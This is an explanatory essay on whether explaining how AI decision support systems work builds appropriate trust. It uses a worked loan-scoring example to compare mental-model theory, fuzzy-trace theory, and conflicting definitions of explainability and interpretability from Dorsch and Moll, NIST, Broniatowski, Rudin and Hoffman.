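# Mental models and trust in automation: whether explaining how an AI system works helps the people who use it

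## Mental models, trust in automation and the main kinds of explanation

A decision support system is a computer program that gives a recommendation to a person, who then makes the decision. Banks use such systems to score loan applications, and child welfare services use them when deciding whether to investigate possible maltreatment. A loan officer, for example, may see a recommendation to refuse an application. The officer knows a lot about lending but very little about machine learning, and has to decide how much weight to give the recommendation in this case. Overruling a sound recommendation may leave the bank with a bad debt, while following a mistaken one turns away a customer who would have repaid.

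Designers of AI systems often assume that explanations help users because people will trust a system once they understand how it produces its outputs. Dorsch and Moll (2024), in *Explainable and Human-Grounded AI for Decision Support Systems*, call this the theory of mental models and reject it. The dispute draws on ideas from psychology and from engineering research on automation, and it depends on what an "explanation" of a machine's output looks like in practice.

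### Mental models

A mental model is a person's internal picture of a system, which they use to predict and explain what the system does. In 1943 the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that the mind builds "small-scale models" of reality and uses them to anticipate events. But according to *What are mental models?*, a page from researchers who work on the theory, cognitive scientists assumed that people reason by the laws of symbolic logic until Philip Johnson-Laird published the book *Mental Models* in 1983. A model in Johnson-Laird's sense is like an architect's blueprint, in that it keeps the structure of the thing and drops most of the detail. A person can inspect the model to learn something nobody stated. For example, someone who hears that a ball is on top of a table can tell that the table is underneath the ball.

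The design researcher Donald Norman applied the idea of mental models to machines and found that people's models were rather poor. In a list that the online library Perlego reproduces, he observed that the models are incomplete and unstable, that people confuse similar devices, and that people keep up "superstitious" habits they know to be unnecessary because the habits take little effort. Much of the time this does no harm. North Dakota State University's *The Psychopathology of Everyday Things by Don Norman* summarises the point that a user needs to understand how controls relate to outcomes, and needs the underlying physics only when things go wrong.

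Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012), in *Tell Me More?*, distinguish functional mental models, which cover how to use a device, from structural ones, which cover how and why it works. Someone who can write and print a letter on a computer has a decent functional model of it, but only a structural model will help if the computer won't turn on.

A functional model can also be good when the structural beliefs behind it are false. Safari Books Online's *What People Think* describes a driver who imagines that the accelerator pedal mechanically opens a valve that lets more fuel into the engine. This may be wrong for the driver's car, but the driver still correctly predicts that pressing the pedal makes the car go faster.

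*User Modelling 2005* (2005) points out that a structural model lets a user predict the effects of any possible sequence of actions, though learning and applying the model take effort. Structural models are also difficult to acquire just by using a device, according to UC Irvine's *Mental models*, so a designer who wants users to have one will usually have to explain it. The loan officer could build a functional model unaided, by noticing over some months that the system is reliable on salaried applicants and erratic on the self-employed, but this would not reveal the formula the system uses.

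With recent systems, users can easily get even the functional part wrong. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, give the example of a coding agent, a program that writes and edits software for the user. Programmers keep a list of files that their version-control software should ignore, and a user may believe that the agent cannot read those files. If that belief is false, the user may unknowingly send sensitive data to an outside company.

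It is hard to find out what mental model a person holds. Researchers have used interviews, drawings, comprehension scales and prediction tests, but Sanchez, Yun and colleagues warn that these methods rest on different assumptions about what a mental model is, which makes their results hard to compare. Asking people whether they understand is risky because people overestimate how well they understand things, a tendency psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a review for the US defence research agency DARPA, see more promise in asking users to predict what the AI will do and then interviewing them. People's models also don't always fit the functional-structural scheme. Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy (2026), in *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, reviewed 88 studies of how people picture AI systems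 and found analogies and human-like framings as well.

### Trust and reliance

The standard definition of trust in a machine comes from *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's (2004) review of the engineering and psychological literature. They define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability, where the agent can be a person or an automated system. Vulnerability is essential because someone with nothing to lose has no need for trust. The loan officer is vulnerable because they depend on a score that could be wrong, and a wrong score could mean a default.

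Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output, whatever one's attitude towards it. In Lee and See's account, beliefs about a system shape the attitude of trust, trust shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action if circumstances allow. For example, an officer may trust the scoring system but lack the time to consult it, or distrust it but follow it anyway because forty applications are waiting.

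People can rely on automation too much or too little. Misuse is relying on automation when it can't do the job adequately. Lee and See cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. Disuse is rejecting automation that would have helped, as some paper-mill operators did with automated controllers. Lee and See attribute these failures partly to a mismatch between trust and the machine's capabilities. They call it overtrust when trust exceeds those capabilities and distrust when it falls short of them.

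Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do, so that people follow the system when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. This takes more than knowing how good the system is overall. If the scoring system is right on 80 of every 100 applications and the officer believes exactly that, the officer's general level of trust is correct, but the officer still doesn't know which 20 recommendations to overrule. Lee and See use "specificity" for how closely trust follows a system's abilities from one function or moment to the next. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, focus mainly on case-by-case calibration and stress that it differs from increasing trust. Displaying a high accuracy figure can make people more willing to accept a system's advice without helping them tell good advice from bad.

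Lee and See distinguish three bases of trust in automation, which Lee and Neville Moray had identified earlier. Performance is what the automation does, including its record of reliability. Process is how it operates, and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether people are using it as intended. A loan officer might trust the scoring system because its past refusals have mostly proved right (performance), because its method of weighing income against debt seems sensible (process), or because the bank commissioned it for this sort of consumer loan (purpose).

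The assumption that understanding builds trust is mainly a claim about process. Lee and See give it some support. They argue that operators tend to trust automation if they can understand its algorithms and it seems capable of achieving the operators' goals. They also hold that people infer one basis of trust from another, such as a sound mechanism from a good record, and that trust with only one basis can be fragile. But they think trust matters most when a machine is too complex for its users to understand completely, so that they have to rely on trust instead. Even though Lee and See make process one of the three foundations of trust, their account therefore leaves open how much of the process a user needs to see.

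### Perceived trust, warranted trust and how researchers measure them

Dorsch and Moll write mostly about perceived trust, which is how trustworthy deployers believe a system to be, whether or not it is. "Deployer" is a term from European Union law for a person or organization that uses an AI system professionally. Their typical deployer is like the loan officer, an expert in the subject but not in machine learning. They think perceived trust is worth raising because of algorithm aversion, in which people reject a model's contribution even though they know it is relevant to the decision.

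Perceived trust can rise for bad reasons, though. Jacovi and Miller (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, call trust warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. If the officer trusts the scoring system because its screens look polished, that trust is unwarranted, because it would stay the same if somebody quietly made the predictions worse. It would be unwarranted even if the predictions happened to be excellent and the officer, by luck, came to no harm. Researchers can apply this definition by measuring people's trust, degrading or improving the system, and measuring trust again. The size of the change indicates how much of the trust was warranted.

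Trust is an attitude, so a questionnaire is the natural way to measure it. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022) recommends the 12-item scale by Jiun-Yin Jian and colleagues. Reliance is observable, so researchers measure it from what people do. One measure is the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves towards the advice as a fraction of the distance between their first estimate and the advice. If a loan officer first puts an applicant's chance of repaying at 80%, the system puts it at 40%, and the officer settles on 60%, the officer has moved half the distance and the weight of advice is 0.5.

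Another behavioural measure is the switch percentage, which is how often people abandon their own prediction for the system's. Suppose the officer judges 100 applications alone, then sees the system's recommendations, disagrees with 30 of them and switches to the system's answer on 12. The switch percentage is 12 of the 30 disagreements, or 40%. Dorsch and Moll treat this as an objective measure of perceived trust, though they acknowledge that it captures deference rather than attitude. In Lee and See's terms, it measures reliance.

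The figure alone also does not show whether the reliance was appropriate. Suppose the system was right in 20 of the 30 disagreements. If the officer switched to the system's answer in 8 of those 20 cases and in 4 of the other 10, the officer followed good and bad advice at the same rate, 40%, and was not telling them apart. If all 12 switches had been among the 20, the overall rate would still have been 40%, but the officer's judgement would have been far better.

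Scharowski and colleagues suspect that loose use of the word "trust" helps explain why studies disagree about whether transparency increases it. One experiment they cite defined trust as how often people relied on the machine, and another used a survey scale. These measures can give different results. In a study by Mary Dzindolet and colleagues, participants rated some automated aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them.

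### One refusal, explained in six ways

"Explaining" a recommendation can mean several different things, which a small invented loan model illustrates. The model starts every application at a baseline score of −0.4, the score of someone with average income, debt and time in the job, and then adjusts it for each of those attributes.

| | Average applicant | This applicant | Effect on score |
|---|---|---|---|
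| Baseline | | | −0.4 |
| Income | $40,000 | $55,000 | +0.9 |
| Debt | $10,000 | $32,000 | −1.1 |
| Years in job | 4 | 7 | +0.3 |
| **Total** | | | **−0.3** |

The model converts the total score into a probability of approval using the logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^−score), where e is about 2.718. A score of zero gives 50%. A score of −0.3 gives 1 / (1 + 1.35), or 43%, which is below half, so the model recommends refusal.

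The fullest explanation is the formula itself. With income and debt in thousands of dollars, it runs:

score = −0.4 + 0.06 × (income − 40) − 0.05 × (debt − 10) + 0.1 × (years − 4)

Together with the logistic conversion, this is a complete how-it-works explanation, an account of the internal process that produced the system's output. Anyone who has it can calculate the result for any applicant. Large neural networks contain too many numbers for anyone to work through the equivalent formula by hand, so researchers have developed partial substitutes.

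A feature graph charts how much each input, or feature, pushed the prediction up or down. For this applicant, it would show bars of +0.9 for income, −1.1 for debt and +0.3 for years in the job. Two methods produce most such charts. SHAP (Shapley Additive exPlanations) uses a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing credit among players. It averages what each feature contributes over every possible subset of the other features. If SHAP treats the three features as independent, it returns exactly these bars for this model's score, because the score is already a plain sum. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) fits a simpler model to the original's behaviour around one case and charts the simpler model. LIME takes less computation than SHAP, but Dorsch and Moll note that it may capture less of how features interact.

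Anchors, a method by Marco Ribeiro and colleagues, produces if-then rules that hold with high precision. In the present case, a rule would be "if debt is above $30,000, income is at most $55,000 and time in the job is under nine years, then refuse." The officer can apply this to the next applicant without any arithmetic, but might wrongly expect an approval when the rule doesn't apply. If the debt were $28,000 and everything else stayed the same, the rule would no longer apply, but the score would be −0.1 and the model would still refuse.

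A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the input that would have changed the output. If this applicant's debt had been $24,000, its effect on the score would have been −0.7 instead of −1.1, the total would have been +0.1, and the probability of approval would have been 52%, so the model would have approved the loan. Methods that generate counterfactuals typically search for a small change that produces the desired output, but often more than one would work. Eleven years in the job would also have brought this applicant's total to +0.1. Somebody has to choose which alternative the officer sees, and an applicant can do more about a debt than about years already worked.

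A prototype explanation compares the case with a representative example from the model's training data. The officer might read that the most similar earlier applicant, with a similarity of 9 out of 10, earned $52,000, owed $31,000, had been in the job for six years and was in the refused group. Dorsch and Moll compare this to a doctor thinking of patients with similar symptoms, or a lawyer looking to precedent. It comes naturally to people who work from cases. The officer still has to judge which similarities mattered.

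The last kind of explanation is model confidence, the probability that a model assigns to its own prediction. A 43% chance of approval means the model is 57% confident in refusing. Zhang and colleagues, whose participants predicted people's incomes with a model's help, expressed confidence as the number of times out of 10 that the model was correct on similar individuals. Here that would be about 6. This wording is accurate only if the model's probabilities match how often it is right, and Zhang and colleagues checked that theirs did. (Engineers also call this match "calibration", but it is a property of the model, not of anybody's trust.) A confidence statement contains nothing about income, debt or jobs, but it shows at a glance, unlike the formula and the graph, that this refusal was a close call.

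A reader could in principle recover the 57% from the feature graph. Zhang and colleagues point out that the contributions can be summed, and that a total near zero means low confidence. For the loan, the officer would have to add the three bars to the baseline to get −0.3, put −0.3 through the logistic function to get 43%, and subtract that from 100%. Dorsch and Moll doubt that people without technical training will do this, and the example supports their doubt. The long debt bar stands out most on the chart and makes the refusal look decisive. An officer who added up the bars but left out the baseline would get +0.1 and conclude that the model had recommended approval.

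## What explainability and interpretability mean, and why the definitions conflict

Researchers and standards bodies use "explainability" and "interpretability" to describe what they want from accounts like the six in the loan example. Many treat the words as synonyms, and those who separate them disagree about which word has which meaning. If a bank asked for an "interpretable" scoring system, a supplier could deliver a list of weights, a plain sentence for the loan officer or a simpler model, and could support any of these with a published definition.

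### The rival definitions

Dorsch and Moll use "interpretability" to mean an understanding of a model's internal workings. They quote Christoph Molnar, who writes on machine learning and describes it as understanding how a model makes decisions, based on a view of all its features, weights and structure. For them, "explainability" goes further and gives deployers insights they can understand about particular outcomes. They see a growing consensus for separating the two terms, citing Amazon Web Services, and would divide the research field the same way. Interpretable AI would study a model's internal workings, and explainable AI would work out how to turn interpretations into explanations that suit a deployer's knowledge of machine learning.

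*Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), nearly reverses these definitions. It defines an explanation as a description of the mechanism that led to an output, usually in technical detail and often so that somebody can improve the algorithm. An interpretation gives the output's meaning in context, based on the system's purpose and the user's goals and values. In Broniatowski's example of a car's check-engine light, the explanation is that the car's software detected irregular fuel flow, while the interpretation, for the driver, is that the car needs to go to a mechanic.

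The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whom Broniatowski quotes, applies the words to two kinds of model. She calls a model interpretable if its builders have constrained its form so that it is useful to someone or fits what people know about the subject (for example, that more debt should never raise a credit score). An explainable model, in her usage, is a second model built afterwards to explain a black box, a model whose workings people cannot follow. LIME's simpler model is one example of an explainable model.

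The three sets of definitions sort the materials of the refused loan differently:

| | Interpretability | Explainability |
|---|---|---|
| Dorsch and Moll | A data scientist understands the formula and its weights | The officer learns that a debt of $24,000 would have led to approval |
| Broniatowski | The officer learns that the applicant would probably struggle to repay, and that a default would hurt applicant and bank alike | The officer receives the formula, the applicant's figures and the resulting 43% |
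| Rudin | The bank makes its predictions with the three-term formula itself | The bank uses a neural network and adds a LIME chart |

The formula falls under interpretability for Dorsch and Moll and for Rudin, and under explainability for Broniatowski.

Broniatowski notes that computer scientists often use "explainability" and "interpretability" interchangeably, and quotes a well-known definition by Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim that describes interpretability partly as an ability "to explain". Companies that sell tools for managing AI risk have published conflicting glossaries. Credo AI uses "interpretability" for understanding a model's internal mechanics and "explainability" for understandable justifications, which it thinks are possible even when a model is too complex to interpret fully. Holistic AI defines explainability as the extent to which people can put the internal mechanics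 in human terms.

NIST has sided with Broniatowski. Its *AI RMF 1.0*, a voluntary risk management framework released in January 2023, defines explainability as a representation of the mechanisms underlying a system's operation, and interpretability as the meaning of the system's output in the context of its designed purpose. As a rule of thumb, NIST says that transparency concerns "what happened", explainability concerns "how" the system made a decision, and interpretability concerns "why" it made the decision and what the decision means to the user. NIST is revising the framework, according to the framework's web page, but still offers version 1.0 there, so these remain its current definitions.

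The rule of thumb is less helpful than it looks because "why" is ambiguous. Credo AI associates "why" with explainability. An applicant who asks why the system refused the loan could reasonably be told "your score was below zero" or "you owe too much", but only the second answer would mean much to them.

NIST's own staff have also written about explanation without using the distinction. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021) uses the single word "explanation" and sets separate requirements for it. Broniatowski was a co-author, and his own paper for NIST came out the same year. An explanation is meaningful if its intended recipients understand it, and it has "explanation accuracy" if it correctly reflects how the system produced the output. An explanation can meet either requirement and fail the other. The loan formula is perfectly accurate,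 but the officer may not understand it. "Refused because of too little time in the job" is easy to understand but false, since this applicant's years in the job raised the score.

### Mechanism and meaning in Broniatowski's account

Broniatowski separates explanation from interpretation because people judge an explanation against the system's implementation and an interpretation against the system's purpose. In one of Broniatowski's examples, a program estimates that a patient with an upper respiratory infection has a 5% to 10% chance of a bacterial illness, and recommends no antibiotics. An explanation would list the program's variables, such as fever, cough, a sore throat and swollen lymph nodes, and the weight on each. It would show only that multiplying the variables by their weights and combining the results gives 5% to 10%.

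From the interpretation, the doctor would learn that antibiotics are very unlikely to help, could have uncomfortable side effects, and, if used needlessly, could harm other people by promoting resistance. It supports the same recommendation with reasons a doctor already cares about and can follow without statistics.

Broniatowski also draws on the engineer Jens Rasmussen, who studied how technical experts think about complicated installations such as nuclear power plants. Rasmussen arranged descriptions of a system in levels, from its purpose at the top to its physical parts at the bottom. In Broniatowski's version for a lending system, the top level is recommending loans. The levels below it are working out a credit score, the neural network that does so, the computation and the workstation. Asking "how?" moves a person down a level and asking "why?" moves them up, so the credit score is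 both how the system arrives at a recommendation and why the neural network is running. Whether a statement counts as explanation or interpretation seems to depend partly on the level where the listener starts.

People can use a level only if they have the expertise for it, so Broniatowski expects different audiences to need different accounts. A developer who knows nothing about lending can use a detailed mechanism to check that a program meets its accuracy target, but may miss what the target means for borrowers. A loan officer will probably find the same detail confusing. Someone who knows both subjects can use the mechanism to make the system serve its users better. If the explanation for a run of refusals is that the training data were unbalanced, the developer can collect more data and retrain the model, but the officer can do little except perhaps stop using the system.

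### Fuzzy-trace theory

The psychological part of the argument rests on fuzzy-trace theory, Valerie Reyna's account of decision-making under risk. According to the theory, people take in information in several forms. A verbatim representation preserves the detail, such as a 6% chance of rain, while a gist representation preserves the bottom-line meaning, such as "essentially no chance of rain". People form these representations in parallel and do not derive the gist from the exact figure. If the theory is right, a designer can add any amount of detail about an AI system's calculation without helping the user understand what the result means or decide what to do.

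According to the theory, people then decide using the least precise representation that still makes a meaningful distinction between the options. The most basic gists are categories, especially "some" and "none". If all the options fall into the same category, people compare them as more or less, and if that doesn't settle the decision, they use exact numbers. They then apply their values to choose between the options. For example, someone deciding whether to go to the beach thinks that a beach with no rain is fun, that a beach with some rain isn't, and that fun is good.

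Broniatowski shows how gist can beat a literal reading with some invented programs for detecting malicious accounts on a social media platform. One is right 52.4% of the time and another only 26.7%. A novice who goes by the numbers prefers the program with 52.4%. A computer scientist notices that there are only two possible answers, malicious or not, and that the training data contain equal numbers of each. Tossing a coin would score 50%, so the gist of 52.4% is "essentially no accuracy". The program that scores 26.7% is wrong 73.3% of the time, and since there are only two answers, swapping its labels turns every wrong answer into a right one. Flipped, it is 73.3% accurate. (The other scores that Broniatowski lists for this program are arithmetically impossible alongside 26.7%, but the point about flipping stands.)

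The example also shows a limit of the argument. The computer scientist extracts the right gist by using structural knowledge of how two-class programs work and how people train them. A loan officer who saw "26.7% accurate" would conclude that the program was useless. People may decide by gist, but getting a good one from a machine's raw output can take expertise that deployers lack, and then somebody else has to state it for them.

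Fuzzy-trace theorists hold that experts rely on gist more than novices do, at least within their own field. Broniatowski cites NASA engineers who sorted choices about launching cargo missions into "costly" and "costless". Expert tennis players tended to justify their actions by the goals of the game, while novices focused on the mechanics of particular movements. An experienced doctor may choose the right treatment even after getting the probabilities wrong. On this view, an expert in lending wants to know what a recommendation means and has little interest in coefficients.

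Some evidence from medical imaging is consistent with this. In *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2023), doctors and students judged AI models with the help of heat maps, which highlight the parts of an image that are supposed to have influenced the model. When asked to describe their thinking, the students tended to mention a score for how faithfully the heat map reflected the model, while the doctors tended to mention whether the heat map matched their medical knowledge. One doctor considered "whether the model looked at the relevant anatomy", which does not fit neatly on either side of Broniatowski's distinction because it concerns the model's process but is expressed in medical terms.

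People also differ within a profession. Those with more mathematical ability can make better sense of exact figures, and some people enjoy effortful thinking more than others. Broniatowski reports that users with a background in computer science, especially those with doctoral training, were more likely to call a system useful and trustworthy if they understood how it worked. This finding favours the theory of mental models for that group, but they are the users who least resemble a typical deployer.

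*From Cognitive to Computational Modeling* (2022) accepts that experiments support a model of risky choice that Broniatowski and Reyna built from the theory, but objects that the model's concepts lack precise definitions, so applying it takes human judgement. This is a practical problem for designers because Broniatowski tells them that a system's output must communicate the gist, so they need some way to establish what the gist is.

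The antibiotic example shows how much can depend on that judgement. Broniatowski interprets a 5% to 10% chance of bacterial illness as a "virtually nil" likelihood that antibiotics would help. But 5% to 10% is also "some" chance rather than none, and Broniatowski acknowledges that an expert doctor might prescribe antibiotics because it is better to be safe than sorry. The same number therefore supports two gists that lead to opposite decisions, and a designer who puts "virtually nil" on the screen has chosen between them for the doctor.

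Doctors do seem to vary in this way. *Categorical Risk Perception Drives Variability in Antibiotic Prescribing in the Emergency Department* (Klein, Martinez et al., 2017) used fuzzy-trace theory to survey emergency clinicians about the risks of antibiotics and compared their answers with their prescribing. The study covered 69 clinicians and 17 months of prescriptions (One Health Trust, 2017). As its title indicates, it attributed differences in prescribing to how clinicians categorised the risks. Reyna and Broniatowski were among the researchers, so this support comes from the theory's own proponents, but it does draw on records of real treatment.

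### The antibiotic-prescribing study

None of this evidence directly compares doctors given a mechanism with doctors given a gist of the same AI model. *Evaluating the Explainability and Interpretability of AI Systems*, a set of slides by Broniatowski, Reyna and colleagues, describes a planned experiment that would. Medical students, residents (doctors in specialist training) and attendings (fully qualified senior doctors) will decide whether to prescribe antibiotics to hypothetical emergency patients.

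The researchers plan to use two simple models from an earlier study of respiratory infections at Tan Tock Seng Hospital in Singapore. One is a logistic regression, the same type of formula as the loan model, and the other is a decision tree, which reaches an answer through a series of branching questions. Both classify an infection as viral or possibly bacterial. Six groups of participants, one for each combination of model and style, will see a model described in one of three styles: a verbatim account, a gist from a computer scientist's perspective or a gist from a clinician's perspective. A seventh group will see no model.

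Every participant then judges eight patients. One is a 39-year-old woman who has had a productive cough, a sore throat, fever and shaking chills for nine days, with no other known illness. The clinical guideline, the gist a physician would form and the model's output can each favour withholding antibiotics or not, and the eight cases cover every combination. In some cases the model's output contradicts both the guideline and the gist, so the researchers can see which of them a participant follows.

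Broniatowski and colleagues expect experienced doctors to rely on gist and be less swayed by the model. They expect people with a weaker grasp of the gist to defer to the model more, even when it is wrong, and more numerate participants to be able to extract the gist from the verbatim account. They also predict that ratings of a model's interpretability will correlate with people's confidence in their numerical ability, independently of their actual ability. If so, a questionnaire that asks users whether they find a system interpretable would partly measure their self-confidence.

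These are only predictions. When the researchers prepared the slides, they had not finalised the survey or run a pilot, and no results appear to have come out by December 2026. The study should be informative if they carry it out, because doctors with similar training will receive different accounts of the same model, so differences in their decisions can be attributed to the content of those accounts. The researchers expect people to agree with a model more often when it is interpretable and explainable, but this measure needs care because agreeing with a mistaken model is misuse, in Lee and See's sense. The cases where the model departs from the guideline should help to distinguish misuse from justified agreement.

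Even this team struggles to use its own terms consistently. In the slides, it promises participants a "gist explanation", which should be a contradiction in terms under Broniatowski's 2021 definitions.

According to CAMO-Net's *How AI decision support influences antibiotic prescribing* (2025), clinicians using an AI system for antibiotic advice opened its explanations in only 9% of the cases where they were available. CAMO-Net, a research network on the use of antimicrobial drugs, takes this as a sign that clinicians put speed, clarity and trust ahead of technical detail. The 9% figure fits Broniatowski's expectations, but it is equally consistent with clinicians being too busy to open anything optional. It also can't show whether more clinicians would have read a clinical gist.

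### What turns on the words

Dorsch and Moll complain that the field designs its explanations for developers rather than typical deployers. People who know about lending or medicine, but not machine learning, receive accounts of a model's internals that only a developer can use. In Dorsch and Moll's terms, these deployers receive interpretations but need explanations. NIST's definitions reverse the two terms, but the complaint is the same.

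Broniatowski makes much the same complaint as Dorsch and Moll, but with the two terms reversed. Broniatowski thinks methods such as LIME and SHAP mostly help developers look for faults, and that experts in other fields lack the training to use them and shouldn't be expected to acquire it. Dorsch and Moll suggest that feature graphs may suit interpretable AI better than explainable AI. All three are saying that a bar chart of feature contributions would serve a loan officer poorly. Dorsch and Moll also argue that the theory of mental models erases the distinction between interpretability and explainability. That argument too has to be based on what developers and deployers need, because other writers swap the meanings of the two words.

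Because the definitions conflict, a reader who learns that an experiment found "interpretability" improved trust still has to find out whether participants saw model weights, a plain-language summary or a simpler model. Laws add their own wording. Adopting NIST's terms doesn't settle what a loan officer should see, because NIST recommends describing how a system functions in ways that suit the user's role, knowledge and skill. Under that advice, a designer can explain a mechanism to a lay user as well as to a developer.

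Two of the disagreements are about more than terminology. Rudin thinks that when the stakes are high, organisations should use a simple model instead of explaining a complicated one. Broniatowski replies that a simple model is simple mainly to data scientists. The reader still has to be able to make sense of a short list of rules or a three-term formula, and neither connects the result to anything the reader values. The loan formula, for example, could easily meet Rudin's standard without meeting Broniatowski's.

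The other disagreement is over whether an account for deployers has to describe the model at all. Dorsch and Moll want deployers to have insight into how the model arrived at an outcome. Broniatowski's interpretation of the antibiotic recommendation covers the likely benefit, the side effects and resistance, but not the model. That kind of account is enough for the driver with the check-engine light, because a mechanic will look at the engine. The doctor has no such specialist to rely on, and has to judge on the spot whether the recommendation is right for this patient. Broniatowski points out that an expert might overrule it for a patient who is especially susceptible to bacterial infection. Before doing so, the doctor would want to know whether the program had already taken that susceptibility into account. The doctor can't learn this from the interpretation, but can from the explanation,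 which lists the program's variables. These are all signs and symptoms of the current illness, so the program did not consider susceptibility.

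## The case that understanding how a system works builds trust

A doctor who checks which variables an antibiotic program uses is relying on knowledge of how the program works to decide how far to trust it. *Metrics for Explainable AI*, by Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), builds a general model of explanation around this idea. Dorsch and Moll cite their work as a source of the theory of mental models.

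Hoffman and colleagues worked within DARPA's explainable AI programme, which focused on deep neural networks and other machine learning systems. In their review for the same programme, Mueller and colleagues wrote that a manager can understand a simple statistical model and defend its results to shareholders and regulators, but can't do this with a deep network. They thought an explanation could persuade people to accept a deep network, but only if those people came to understand how it works, what mistakes it can make and what safety measures surround it.

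### From a good explanation to better performance

Hoffman and colleagues hypothesize a chain of effects. Instruction gives users a first mental model of the task and the system. Experience with the system, including the explanations it generates, refines that model. Users with a better mental model trust the system appropriately, rely on it at the right times and perform better. They drew up this chain mainly to show what researchers would have to measure to test it.

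One measure of an explanation's quality is its "goodness", which researchers who had no part in creating it judge on a checklist. Another is satisfaction, meaning how well users feel they understand the system, which they rate after working with it. In a small trial of the satisfaction scale, eight volunteers rated good and bad explanations of how cruise control works, how computers predict hurricanes and how mobile phones find directions. Experts had written the good versions, and the researchers had written the bad ones, which were sparse, partly irrelevant and sometimes wrong. The good versions averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30, a large gap but only marginally significant with so few raters.

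Hoffman and colleagues note in *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), a revision of the framework, that satisfied users may still be wrong about the system. Explanations can even reinforce a faulty mental model, for example by overwhelming people with detail or by making them too aware of their ignorance to ask questions.

An explanation also has to answer the question the user has in mind. Hoffman and colleagues list ten questions that lead people to seek explanations, with the goal behind each. Someone who asks "How does it work?" wants the satisfaction of understanding the system as a whole. Other questions are about failure, such as what to do when the system gets something wrong. They connect trust with "What will it do next?", because they think trust comes from being able to observe and predict the system. On this list, knowing how a system works would build trust only indirectly, by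 making the system more predictable.

### Finding out what users understand

Hoffman and colleagues review about a dozen ways to discover a person's mental model. In a prediction task for the loan system, a researcher would show the officer new applications and ask what the system will recommend, how confident the officer is and why. In self-explanation, or "teach-back", the officer would describe the system in their own words. In a diagramming task, the officer would draw the system's parts and how they connect.

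Researchers can estimate how complete a user's mental model is by scoring the user's explanation of a system against an expert's. An expert's three-sentence explanation of cruise control, for instance, contains ten concepts (such as the rotation of the drive shaft), seven relations between them and six propositions. The user's score is the share of these that their own explanation includes.

The team recommends using more than one method because the results can disagree. In one study they cite, people who drew better diagrams did not make better predictions. In another, people controlled a simulated industrial process well despite a limited or even incorrect understanding of it. The second finding fits the theory poorly because, even if the operators had good functional models, they did not need an accurate account of the mechanism to perform well.

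According to Hoffman and colleagues, a primary hypothesis of explainable AI is that a user who performs well must have a good mental model. They say this is "not to be taken for granted" and suggest testing it by comparing the mental models of the best and worst performers with each other and with an expert's. In *Measures for explainable AI*, they also question whether correct predictions prove a good mental model, and remark that if a user can predict what the AI will do, it is unclear why anyone needs the AI.

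By 2023 they were calling their original chain "deficient" as a psychological model. They added a looser account in which people make sense of a system in many different ways, and some never become curious about it. They also reported that later research suggested people need fewer than ten cases to form a reasonable mental model and begin to trust an AI system. If that holds up, users learn a good deal just by watching a system work.

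### Appropriate trust

Hoffman and colleagues want explanations to produce appropriate trust, which may mean less trust than before. In their example, a sceptical user receives a good explanation of an image classifier and comes to trust it with good reason. The classifier then makes a mistake that no human would make, and the user stops believing any of its classifications, including the sound ones. Further explanations and use may lead the user to trust it for some tasks and mistrust it for others, a mixture that Hoffman and colleagues regard as normal. They also want users to recognise when not to trust a system that is working exactly as designed.

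For this reason they dislike the word "calibration", which suggests to them that trust settles at a single ideal value. Most of this criticism does not apply to case-by-case calibration, but their point about time still does, because researchers usually measure trust once, at the end of an experiment, and miss how it rises and falls.

Their own trust questionnaire doesn't measure whether users' trust is appropriate. One item asks users whether they can count on the tool "to be correct all the time". A loan officer who knows that the scoring system is right on 80 of every 100 applications should disagree, which would lower the officer's trust score. Researchers therefore need to read the questionnaire alongside a record of when the officer followed the system and whether the system's output was right.

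### The theory as an argument

Dorsch and Moll know of no philosophical defence of the theory of mental models, so they reconstruct one:

1. Developing trust in a decision support system requires developing a mental model.
2. Good mental models consist of explanations of how the system generates outputs.
3. Therefore, deployers will perceive the system as trustworthy if they receive such explanations.

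The conclusion doesn't follow from the premises, because "requires" means that something is necessary, and the conclusion treats explanation as sufficient. The argument also needs to show that deployers who receive an explanation will form a good mental model from it, and that anyone with a good mental model of a system will perceive it as trustworthy.

With these additions the argument is roughly valid, but the last premise is false. Suppose the loan officer learns that the system judges self-employed applicants on their latest year's income alone, and knows that these incomes vary a lot from year to year. The officer then has a better mental model and trusts the system less, and both changes are improvements. A more defensible premise is that people with a good mental model will trust a system if it deserves trust. The conclusion then becomes that explanations raise trust in good systems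 and lower it in bad ones, which is close to what Hoffman and colleagues hope for.

The reconstruction is narrower than its source in another way. Hoffman and colleagues include both "How does it work?" and "What mistakes can it make?" among the questions an explanation should answer. Dorsch and Moll find "how it works" too vague and interpret it as how the system generates outputs. They justify this by saying that, under the theory, a good explanation is one that helps people predict outputs. But people can often predict outputs from a functional model, as the driver with the imaginary fuel valve does, so an explanation can meet that standard without describing mechanisms.

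Dorsch and Moll have some support for their reading. Six of the seven items on the 2023 satisfaction scale mention how the tool works, and the last is about whether the explanation shows how accurate the tool is. A 2018 trial version also had an item on whether the explanation helped users judge when to trust the tool and when not to, but the 2023 scale does not. Researchers who used the scale alone would mostly reward explanations of how the tool works. Dorsch and Moll also acknowledge that they concentrate on perceived trust to keep their argument concise, and that the fuller standard is trust calibration.

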